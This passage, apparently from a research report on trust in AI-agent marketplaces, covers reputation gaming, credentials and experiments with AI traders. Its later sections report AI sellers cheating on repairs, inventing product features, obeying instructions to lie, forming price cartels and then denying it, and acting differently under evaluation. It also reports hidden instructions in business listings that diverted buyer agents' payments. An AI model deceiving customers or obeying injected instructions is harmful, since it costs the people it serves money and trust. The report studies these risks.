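Registrations have continued to grow quickly. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. It found that some people registered the same agent many times from different wallets, a pattern that fits attempts to collect free tokens, while others registered many agents from one wallet. A limit on agents per wallet would stop only the second practice.

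Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when the money in their wallets traced back to the same source. People can share a source of funds for innocent reasons, so some of these reviewers may be genuine. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automated rating than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews typically raised scores on Ethereum and lowered them on BNB Smart Chain.

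Few reviews came with any evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of stablecoin payment that x402 commonly uses. The scores also measured different things. Some reviewers rated agents out of 5, some out of 100, and others entered a revenue figure in dollars.

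The register's built-in summary takes a plain average and puts almost no limit on the size of a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Capping scores at 100 would stop this attack but not a slower one. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could raise its average to 90 with ten perfect ratings from fake customers. Those ten ratings would cost less than three cents on Base, where a rating typically costs about a quarter of a cent.

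Buyers were not meant to rely on that average. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification warns that fake reviewers can inflate reputations, and it leaves judging reviewers to other services. Singh recommends counting only reviews that come from known customers or have proof of payment. On Base, though, only 0.6% of reviews, roughly 700, have proof of payment. An agent's owner could also pay the agent from a second wallet, get the money back and attach the genuine receipt to a fake review.

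Xiong and colleagues suggest using the median score instead of the average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it. They also want to limit the influence of each person or firm, instead of each address. That limit requires a way to tell who is behind an address, which the register does not provide.

Little money depends on these scores yet. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. The study does not show that anyone lost money because of a fake rating. But if faking a reputation costs a fraction of a cent, it can be worthwhile even for these sums, and the reward will grow if agents handle larger purchases.

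### Tying agents to legal persons

Many of these problems would shrink if every agent had a known owner who answered for it. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system in which people can trace each agent to a person who bears the penalties for what it does. Owners would then have a reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully.

If the camera-selling agent's customers could recover their $500 half the time, cheating would pay only if a new name kept more than 79% of the old one's value, up from 53%. If customers could also see that the same person owned both names, the new one would probably keep much less of that value.

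A legal name only partly solves the problem. An owner can hide behind a shell company or pay someone else to register the agent. A victim who lost $100 to an owner in another country may know whom to sue but decide that a lawsuit isn't worthwhile. An owner may also escape liability for harm they could not foresee, as Hadfield and Koh note.

Identity checks can also keep people out. A check costing $5 would be trivial for a business with $1,000 of monthly sales, but it would be more than the median agent on Base had earned in total. People without accepted documents would have to stay out or use an intermediary.

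Using legal names would also reduce privacy. An agent that shops for someone every day may buy medicines, religious books and legal advice, and a shared public record of those purchases under the person's legal name would reveal a lot about them. Legal names might also make discrimination easier than it is on eBay, where buyers usually have only a seller's location to go on.

A lasting pseudonym may give people something to lose, and so restrain them, even when nobody knows who they are. *Online anonymity* (Moore, 2021) reports that online commenters behaved more civilly under stable pseudonyms than under real names. This is only indirect evidence about markets, because commenters are not sellers and do not hold anyone's money.

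Friedman and Resnick propose a way to stop people from escaping a bad reputation by changing names. A certifying body would check each person's identity and give them only one pseudonym per market. People without a certified pseudonym could still take part, but others would distrust them. Honest newcomers would no longer have to accept worse treatment until they had earned trust, because a certified newcomer could not be a cheat returning under another name.

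The certifying body would not need to know which pseudonym belonged to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a sheet and seals it in the envelope. The certifier checks that this person has not applied before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. The applicant can then show the signed sheet to anyone, although the certifier has never seen the pseudonym on it. Software can do the same with encrypted messages.

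One person may have good reason to run many agents, so the pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, and all the owner's agents would share one record. If ten agents like the camera seller shared a record, stealing $500 through one of them would put $10,000 of future fees at risk. The owner could still steal $5,000 by cheating through all ten at once, so a shared record works best when customers notice the first theft quickly.

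Using one pseudonym for all online shopping would make a bad record harder to escape than using a separate one for each site, but it would let others connect purchases that the buyer wanted to keep apart. If nobody can trace a pseudonym to its owner, a cheated customer has no one to sue. A certifier that kept a list of pseudonyms and their owners could identify a cheat to a court, but everyone else would have to trust it to keep the list secret.

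## Vouching, credentials and signals of good faith

An honest newcomer has no record to show, but a third party who knows them can vouch that they are reliable. A vouch can only change how likely the buyer thinks a loss is. If a camera club vouches for a seller who then keeps the buyer's $100, the club owes the buyer nothing, unlike a platform that offers a guarantee.

How much the club's vouching should change the buyer's mind depends on which sellers the club turns away. Suppose 60% of unknown sellers are honest, and the club vouches for 90% of the honest ones and 20% of the cheats. About 87% of the sellers it vouches for are honest, which is above the 77% needed for the camera purchase. If the club vouches for anyone who asks, the figure stays at 60%.

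The club has a reason to be selective if false vouches cost it money. Suppose it charges sellers $5 for a vouch and loses $40 of future business whenever a seller it vouched for cheats. It can then expect to profit only from sellers who are more than 87.5% likely to perform. If a false vouch costs only $10, it can expect to profit from any seller who is more than 50% likely to perform. With a $5 fee, a false vouch has to cost the club about $22 or more before its standards are high enough for the camera buyer.

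### When a signal is informative

People can also try to signal their own quality. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that this works when the signal costs good candidates less than being believed is worth, and costs bad candidates more.

Suppose a camera shop wants a programmer to build its website, and impressing the shop is worth $10 to any applicant, allowing for the chance that someone else gets the job. A good programmer can write a page of detailed plans in $3 worth of time. A weak one struggles to work out what the shop needs, so the same page takes $12 worth of time. Only good programmers write the page, so the shop can use it to identify them.

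Now AI cuts the cost of a page to $1 for good programmers and $1.25 for weak ones. Everyone sends a page, so the shop can't use it to tell them apart. The shop could ask for nine pages, which would cost weak programmers $11.25 and deter them. But good programmers would then spend $9 to prove what they used to prove for $3. If AI made a page cost the same for everyone, asking for more pages wouldn't help the shop identify the good programmers.

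Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches a similar result in a fuller model. Even when employers can still identify the best applicants, the extra work of standing out can outweigh what AI saves. AI companies can profit from this, because a tool that helps weak applicants more than strong ones forces the strong ones to buy more help too. Applicants in the model can also prove themselves in ways AI cannot easily imitate, such as supervised work trials, but employers can offer only a limited number of these.

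### What happened to job applications

Some of the best evidence on whether AI has weakened such signals comes from Freelancer.com, a site where workers send employers a short proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. A language model scored how well each proposal fitted the job. Signs that the worker had understood the job post counted twice as much as general qualities such as clear English, and near copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. The paper measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the post and their application.

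Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal score one standard deviation higher was associated with the same increase in a worker's chance of being hired as a price about $26 lower, when prices averaged $149. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to get higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only a minute and a half on a proposal on average, but this was enough to make the proposals informative.

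After March 2024, a proposal score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15, and it no longer predicted how well the job would go. Proposals from the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took less time tended to score higher, so a well-tailored proposal could now come from someone who had barely read the job post.

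Galdin and Silbert estimated how this could affect hiring by modelling the market before ChatGPT and then removing the information in written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers relied more on price. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for hiring weaker workers. These estimates assume that proposals give employers no information and that employers find no new source of it, so they do not measure what happened after 2022.

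*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation for a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. The study found no change in wages or in how many jobs employers filled, though Cui, Dias and Ye call this result preliminary.

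Employers may have coped by relying more on reputation, though Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability, and newcomers have no reputation. Employers could also fill as many jobs as before but with less suitable people.

Experiments elsewhere show that the effect depends on whom AI helps most. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked evaluators to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and made them more eager to get costlier evidence, such as background checks. When the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, however, evaluators became more accurate, because ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts'.

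In the two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not get applicants more interviews. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written without it, but this helps the people who wrote them only if recruiters can recognise those letters.

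### Signals that AI does not make cheaper

A signal can stay credible even when AI makes messages easy to write, if what the sender loses depends on what they do later. For example, a seller can post a stake, which is money they lose if they cheat. Only a seller who plans to cheat expects to lose it, and using AI to write the offer doesn't reduce that loss.

Volunteers who run open-source software projects used to accept contributions from strangers, partly because writing plausible code took effort. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto argues that AI has removed this barrier. In response, he released Vouch, a tool that lets projects refuse contributions from anyone a trusted member has not vouched for. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* explains that projects can also combine their lists of vouched-for contributors, so a programmer who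 has earned trust in one project does not have to start from nothing in the next.

### How a credential works

AI agents need vouches that software can check. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has one for this called verifiable credentials. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it and a verifier checks it. The standard's second version became official in 2025, according to Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing data.

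Suppose a seller has a good record on one marketplace and wants to use it on another site:

1. The marketplace, as issuer, looks up the seller's history and finds 200 completed sales and three disputes.
2. It puts these facts in a file with the seller's digital identifier and an expiry date, and signs the file with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the marketplace's public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file.
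3. The seller's agent stores the file and shows it to a buyer's agent on the other site. It also signs a fresh message with the seller's own key, to show that it has not simply copied the file.
4. The buyer's agent checks both signatures and the expiry date, and whether the marketplace has withdrawn the credential.
5. The buyer's agent decides whether it trusts the marketplace, and whether three disputes in 200 sales is good enough.

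The marketplace cannot delete every copy of a credential, so the W3C standards let it publish a long string of zeros and ones, with one position for each credential, and withdraw a credential by changing its zero to a one. Because the buyer's agent downloads the whole string, the marketplace does not learn which seller the agent is checking. Dublin Core contrasts credentials with older login systems, in which the company that confirms a person's identity can see which services they use.

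The first four steps are easy to automate, but the fifth still requires judgement. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that being verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims" in a credential. If the marketplace miscounted the disputes or took a bribe to leave some out, every signature would still be valid.

### Webs of trust

A buyer's agent will be shown many credentials from issuers it knows nothing about. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent's reputation could consist of credentials from many issuers, with each credential certifying something specific, such as completing a sale or being proficient at a task. They add that regulators may need the power to revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules.

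In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) develop this into a web of trust, in which agents issue signed credentials to one another. They point out that an agent can inflate a single overall score by accepting only easy tasks. So someone who needs a contract translated would learn more from a credential for legal translation than from a high average over thousands of translated shopping lists.

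Agents can also vouch along a chain. Suppose a buyer's agent hires a second agent to find a camera, and the second agent hires a third to inspect it. The buyer's agent may have no way to watch the inspection. In one proposal, the second agent checks the inspector's work and signs a report on it, and the buyer's agent relies on the second agent's ability to check. Errors build up along the chain. If each of three links is right 90% of the time, and a mistake at any link spoils the result, the chain is right only about 73% of the time, which is less than the camera purchase requires.

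*Intelligent AI Delegation* would also give agents with good reputations more freedom, and cancel their permissions automatically if their scores dropped suddenly. But an outsider can still trick an agent with valid credentials into doing harm. For example, a buyer's agent with genuine permission to spend $110 might read a listing that contains hidden instructions and send the money to a fraudster, who would not have to forge anything.

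### Proof that a human stands behind an agent

Vouches and ratings lose their value if one person can pose as hundreds of people. If a marketplace lets every newcomer make one $100 sale without a deposit, a fraudster with 500 fake accounts could steal $50,000. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this by limiting each person to one account, without necessarily revealing who they are.

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes two methods. BrightID checks a person's connections to people it has already verified. Worldcoin turns an iris scan into a code that nobody else should have, and Tomašev and colleagues report that it doesn't store the image. With either method, people may sell their proof. If 500 people each sold theirs for $30, the fraudster in the example could still make $70 per account, or $35,000 in total.

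A cheated buyer may also need to know who is behind an agent. The head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every action by an agent should be traceable to a real person who can withdraw its authority. The alliance has an interest in wider use of such standards. Like trading under legal names, traceability would help cheated buyers but reduce privacy somewhat.

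### When vouches mislead

A buyer's own agent may recommend a seller who pays the agent's maker. Suppose the maker earns $5 from each purchase and loses $40 of future business when a recommended seller cheats. Like the camera club, it profits only from recommending sellers who are more than 87.5% likely to perform. If a seller adds a $5 commission, the threshold falls to 75%, slightly below the 77% the buyer needs. A signature would prove that the recommendation came from the agent, but it wouldn't show why the agent made it. The buyer would have to know about the commission or get a second opinion from an agent whose maker doesn't receive one.

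A ring of twenty agents can issue 380 certificates to one another, 19 for each agent, and all the signatures will be genuine. Counting certificates is therefore useless, much as counting ratings was on the public register of agents. One defence is to give more weight to vouches from established sources. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, rosslazer describes an index in which vouches count for more if they come from software projects with many stars, a form of public endorsement. This helps only if stars are harder to fake than vouches.

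A stronger defence is to limit how much trust can enter the ring. Suppose a trusted issuer divides 100 points equally among ten agents, and each agent can pass on only points it has received. A ring that fools one of the ten can get at most 10 points. Its members can issue as many certificates as they like, but they have only those 10 points to share.

An issuer can also be honest but careless. Edelman (2006) pointed out that website certifiers are paid for each certificate they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he compared certifications from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, with safety ratings from the service SiteAdvisor, using a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. Dubious sites have more need of a seal, so a certifier that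 checks applicants too lightly can end up certifying a disproportionate number of them.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. TRUSTe's standards covered how sites handled personal information, so a site could meet them and still be unsafe in other ways. Edelman disclosed being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But even if TRUSTe applied its rules well, shoppers who took the seal as a sign of general honesty were mistaken.

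AI agents could increase the penalty for careless vouching. A buyer's agent could look up how often sellers with each issuer's certificate went on to cheat, and ignore issuers with poor records. An issuer would then lose business for false vouches, as the camera club does. But if agents accept any certificate with a valid signature, one careless issuer could let cheats into many markets at once.

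### What a credential proves about the next deal

If the issuer is honest and careful, a credential can prove who stands behind an agent, what the agent has permission to do, or what happened in the past. None of these proves that the seller means to keep the next promise:

| Credential | What it can prove | How the buyer could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A particular firm or person controls the agent | The seller cheats from a country where suing is not worthwhile |
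| Authority | The seller allowed the agent to make this sale | The seller allowed it but never intended to send the camera |
| Past test | The camera worked on 3 November | The seller dropped it on 4 November |

Another weakness of testing is that an AI agent may negotiate honestly in a test but behave differently when it handles real money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites studies in which AI models recognised that they were being evaluated, and others in which they adjusted their behaviour during evaluations.

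Credentials can still give a seller reasons to act in good faith, because cheating would put a known identity or a long record at risk. But a buyer can't tell from a record of 200 sales whether the seller plans to retire after the next sale.

Even so, a buyer may reasonably rely on good credentials instead of paying for protection. In the earlier escrow example, the $5 fee was not worth paying once more than about 94% of sellers were honest. If credentials identified a group of sellers that reliable, buyers could skip escrow with them. But those credentials would then be worth more to a cheat, who could buy or steal one and collect payments that no third party was holding.

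## How AI agents behave when cheating pays

Some people deal honestly even when cheating would be profitable and nobody could punish them, like the second players in the trust game who gave back more than their partner had sent. Buyers need less protection when they deal with such people. Buyers dealing with a business that sells through AI agents can rely on this honesty only if the agents behave the same way. Researchers have tested whether they do by having AI agents trade in simulated markets where cheating is profitable.

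### How people treat customers they could cheat

Credence goods such as repairs are a hard test of honesty, because customers may never find out that a seller cheated them. A workshop with a broken camera to repair can cheat in three ways:

- **Undertreatment:** it tightens a loose wire when the shutter needs replacing, so the camera still doesn't work.
- **Overtreatment:** it replaces the shutter when tightening a wire would have been enough.
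- **Overcharging:** it tightens a wire but charges for a new shutter.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, studied markets of this kind with 936 students, using much the same game as Erlei's later experiment with AI experts. Half the problems were small and half were big. Buyers earned 10 points from a successful repair and 1.6 from staying out of the market. A small repair cost the seller 2 points, and a big one, which fixed either kind of problem, cost 6. Sellers posted a price for each repair, and buyers paid it even if the repair failed.

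When each buyer met one anonymous seller and no rules applied, buyers traded 45% of the time. In theory there should have been no trade, because a seller who cares only about money would always do the small repair and charge for the big one. Most sellers did overcharge when they could, but 27% did the right repair in all 16 rounds. Even so, sellers left 53% of big problems unsolved, and buyers earned an average of 1 point a round, less than they would have received by staying out.

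Requiring sellers to solve the problem, a rule called liability, raised trade to 82% and increased the share of possible gains that people achieved from 18% to 84%. Requiring sellers to charge for the repair they actually did, called verifiability, made little difference.

### The same market with AI agents

Erlei and Meub replaced the students with copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Four sellers competed for four buyers. Some sellers had instructions to maximise their own earnings, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some to maximise the total earnings of both. The rest, the default sellers, had no stated objective. The researchers ran 50 one-shot markets for each combination of objective and rules, 600 in all. The table shows how many buyers chose to trade:

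| Sellers' objective | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Own earnings | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairness | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Total earnings | Almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without liability, trade collapsed in five of the eight combinations. Sellers had to decide in advance how they would treat each buyer, so the researchers could measure dishonesty even when no buyers came. Default and self-interested sellers almost always planned to cheat.

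With no rules, default sellers charged about 5 points for a small repair and 8 for a big one. At those prices, a buyer would gain 3.5 points on average from an honest seller and lose 3 on average to one who always did the small repair and charged for the big one. Buyers were right to stay out, because staying out was worth 1.6 points and buying would have earned them more on average only if the chance of an honest seller was above 4.6/6.5, or about 71%.

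Buyers also avoided the fair sellers, who planned to treat them mostly honestly, because buyers could see only prices and could not tell which sellers were honest. In Erlei's earlier experiment, human buyers who could see the AI experts' objectives mostly avoided the selfish experts.

Under verifiability, all the buyers traded with default sellers, who charged 4 points for a small repair and 7 for a big one. These sellers made 2 points on a small repair and 1 on a big one, so they had a reason to do the small repair every time. A buyer who worked this out would have expected to earn 1 point and stayed out. Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI buyers looked at whether prices were low and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers.

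Liability meant that buyers no longer needed to trust the seller to fix the problem, much as it had when the traders were people rather than AI agents. Default and self-interested sellers charged 8 points for either repair and kept most of the gains, earning 4 points on average while buyers earned 2.

### Why repeated dealing did not make sellers honest

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without liability. Competition lowered prices over the first few rounds, and most buyers started trading. Default sellers and self-interested sellers continued to cheat.

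In some of these markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds but knew only how those sellers had treated them personally. With no rules and self-interested sellers, total income was lower when buyers could identify sellers, at about 9.75 points a round compared with 15 when sellers were anonymous. With default sellers, total income was higher when buyers could identify them, at 322 points over all 16 rounds compared with 234.

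Much of this difference may be chance. Self-interested sellers left every big problem unsolved in both versions, so buyers did better in whichever version had more small problems. Judging from the published averages, about 53% of the buyers who traded had a big problem when sellers were identifiable, but only about 31% did when sellers were anonymous. If half had had a big problem in each version, total income would have been between 10 and 11 points a round in both. The same correction cuts the gap for default sellers from 5.6 points a round to about 2. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that being identifiable either helps or harms these markets.

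It is better evidence that AI buyers did not punish cheats. In the student markets without liability, buyers traded 57% of the time after a successful repair but only 32% of the time after undertreatment. The AI buyers kept trading with sellers who had cheated them, provided the price was low. The table compares markets with no rules in which four identifiable sellers competed:

| Sellers | Buyers who traded | Big problems left unsolved | Overcharging | Average price paid | Seller's income per round |
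|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 85% | 64% | 62% | 5.8 | 2.65 |
| AI, default | 88% | 87% | 100% | 4.6 | 2.17 |
| AI, own earnings | 78% | 100% | 95% | 4.1 | 1.57 |
| AI, fairness | 99% | 5% | 21% | 5.3 | 0.93 |
| AI, total earnings | 100% | 3% | 7% | 3.4 | −1.06 |

The students' income includes 1.6 points for each round without a customer, while AI sellers earned nothing in such rounds. Students cheated a lot, but some were honest without being told to be. The AI sellers were nearly all honest or nearly all dishonest, depending on one line of their instructions. Each AI seller that attracted any buyers served about three of the four, compared with 1.5 for the students, so one dishonest AI seller could affect most of the market.

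AI sellers given the fair objective earned less than half as much as default sellers in these markets, so a business that cared only about profit would not choose that objective. Under verifiability, however, fair sellers earned the most, at 1.15 points a round compared with 0.87 for default sellers. Verifiability did little to make default sellers honest, but it could still give businesses a reason to choose honest instructions.

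The set-up may have encouraged cheating. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", told the model to find a strategy for the game, and, in markets without liability, reminded sellers that they had no legal duty to solve the problem. A model that cheats under these conditions might still be honest with a real customer.

### What people ask their agents to do

If instructions matter this much, buyers depend on the people who write them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per reported point. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

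Honesty fell when people delegated their reports of die rolls to a simple program, and how far it fell depended on how they instructed the program. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each possible roll, and about 50% when they chose example data for the program to learn from. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Similarly, a camera seller who would never write "hide the scratch" might tell an agent to get the best possible price.

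In another experiment, people wrote instructions for a die-roll task in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, whether they were instructing a person or a machine. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible in this task and a similar one about tax, although the researchers paid them to comply. Four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task, where cheating took money from the Red Cross. A business that replaces its sales staff with AI agents like these loses the employees who would have refused to lie.

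General reminders about honesty had little effect on most of the models. The most reliable safeguard was a sentence at the end of the person's own message explicitly forbidding false reports. Newer models may refuse more often, but that would not change how people behave when an interface lets them avoid spelling out a lie. The stakes were tiny, at no more than 60 cents in the die-roll task, so the experiments may not predict how people would act if more money were at stake or a customer might get angry.

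### Whether honest instructions or penalties are enough

An AI agent may be dishonest even when its owner is honest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI sellers write listings for products from real catalogues. The sellers knew some of each product's true features and could add others. When they were under pressure to win sales, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though they had instructions to be honest.

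Of six ways of asking the models to be honest, only a warning that false claims would damage the seller's reputation made much difference, and only for two of the four models. GPT-4.1-mini still made up 48% of the features it added, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43%.

They then designed a penalty for platforms that can see complaints but not whether a listing is true. If *D* is the complaint rate and *r* is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1, the penalty reduces that reputation by

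*c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold *τ* protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and *τ* was 7.5%, so an honest seller normally lost nothing. A seller with a 20% complaint rate was penalised for the 12.5 points above the threshold. With *λ* at 3.6, the penalty was 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none, because buyers check trusted sellers' claims less carefully and so complain less often. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

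The penalty reduced dishonest sellers' sales, but on its own it barely changed what they wrote. They became more honest only when software also sent them a note after their rating fell, asking them to reconsider what might have hurt their sales. The note did not mention honesty. When it stayed in the sellers' memory, the share of added features that were false settled at about 20% for Llama 3.3 and 16% for Gemma 3, the two models that had lied most.

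Reputations and stakes are meant to make cheating unprofitable, but they deter only sellers who connect their losses with their own behaviour. Stronger models may make that connection without being reminded of it, but they may also get better at predicting when nobody will complain.

Making sellers put down a deposit on each claim can deter false claims when buyers can check them. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* that GPT-4o sellers exaggerated quality when only ratings restrained them, and did so less when they could lose a deposit for a false claim. A seller who collects $100 for a worthless camera but loses a $120 deposit is $20 worse off. A deposit would not stop a workshop from replacing a camera's shutter unnecessarily, because the customer can't tell whether it needed replacing.

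### How well AI buyers protect their principals

A careful agent could protect a buyer even if the sellers are dishonest. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested this in a market simulated at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. One customer wanted a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents, compare offers and pay.

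An order that met every requirement was worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If a dish usually costs $11, a customer who pays $10 gains $12 if the order is right and loses $10 if it is wrong. When agents were given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

Agents did worse when they had to find businesses themselves, especially from long lists. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

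Every model also favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage, far more than they could gain by offering better quality. If the offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. But the habit would help a fraudster, who can offer a non-existent camera instantly while an honest seller is still checking whether theirs has sold. A marketplace could remove the advantage by collecting offers for a minute and showing them all at once.

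The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate customers' agents. Some used fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about rivals. Others hid instructions in their descriptions, such as a fake emergency notice against contacting competitors.

| Customer's agent | Fake awards, reviews and warnings | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
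| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strongest version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Diverted some payments | Often diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Diverted more payments, especially fake awards and reviews | Often diverted all payments |

The stronger models mostly did better, so this weakness may continue to fade, though fraudsters can also use stronger models to write the manipulation.

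*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as buyers in a simulated used-car market. One fraudster sold bad cars under several names and replaced any name whose rating fell too low. When the fraudster controlled nine of the twelve seller names, it received only 10% to 17% of the revenue, so the buyers avoided most of its cars.

Buyers still made costly mistakes. Honest sellers had near-perfect ratings and the fraudster's seller names had ratings of about 40% to 50%, but buyers did not use this difference consistently. When the fraudster controlled half the seller names, buyers using Gemini 3 Flash lost a lot of money overall. Telling buyers to compare each car's description with its price and the seller's rating cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers close to breaking even. A small model trained to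 act as a buyer also did better than the larger models. Buyers' carelessness therefore looks fairly easy to correct.

### Whether newer models cheat less

Some of the newest evidence on sellers comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and deals with suppliers who may try to exploit it. In another version, several models compete.

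Newer models have not been steadily more honest in these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics but that they returned with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

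In a later test, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the most money, averaging $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented competing quotes and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

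Some of this behaviour harms customers more than the rest. A seller that breaks a price-fixing agreement deceives its rivals, but its customers pay less. Ignoring a justified refund request takes money directly from a customer.

The models recognized that they were in a simulation, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, so they may have treated lying as part of a game. Andon Labs' co-founder argues that this is little reassurance, because nobody has established that models can reliably tell simulated businesses from real ones. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's own tests found Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models. Both results could be right if the model behaves worse when its task is to make money in a competitive business.

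Better models will probably fix the mistakes of buyers' agents sooner than the dishonesty of sellers' agents. Users want shopping agents to compare offers and notice when a seller has a reason to cheat, so developers have a clear incentive to improve these skills. But a business may earn less if its sales agent stops lying, and a more capable agent may be better at following an instruction to maximise profit. Developers could train their models to refuse to deceive customers even when the seller tells them to, but customers would then rely on the developer as well as the seller.

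## Whether people can trust the agents that act for them

An agent that vets sellers, arranges escrow and pursues refunds reduces its user's need to trust the seller. But the user has to give the agent money and let it make decisions. One objection to the substitution argument is therefore that agents only move the need for trust from the seller to the agent and the company behind it.

Using an agent can even increase the amount of trust a buyer needs. Suppose an agent saves the buyer $5 worth of time by buying the $100 camera, and it can log in to the buyer's bank account, which holds $3,000. If a failure could empty the account, the formula for required trust gives 3,000/3,005, so delegating is worthwhile only if the agent is safe more than 99.8% of the time. A signed mandate that caps spending at $110 lowers this to 110/115, or about 96%. That is still well above the 77% the buyer needs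 from the seller, because the camera is worth $30 more to the buyer than it costs, while the agent saves them only $5.

### Competence, loyalty and security

An incompetent agent buys the wrong camera or overlooks a cracked lens. A disloyal agent buys a suitable camera from whichever shop pays the agent's maker a commission. An insecure agent obeys an outsider, as some agents did in Microsoft's simulated marketplace when they read instructions hidden in a business's description.

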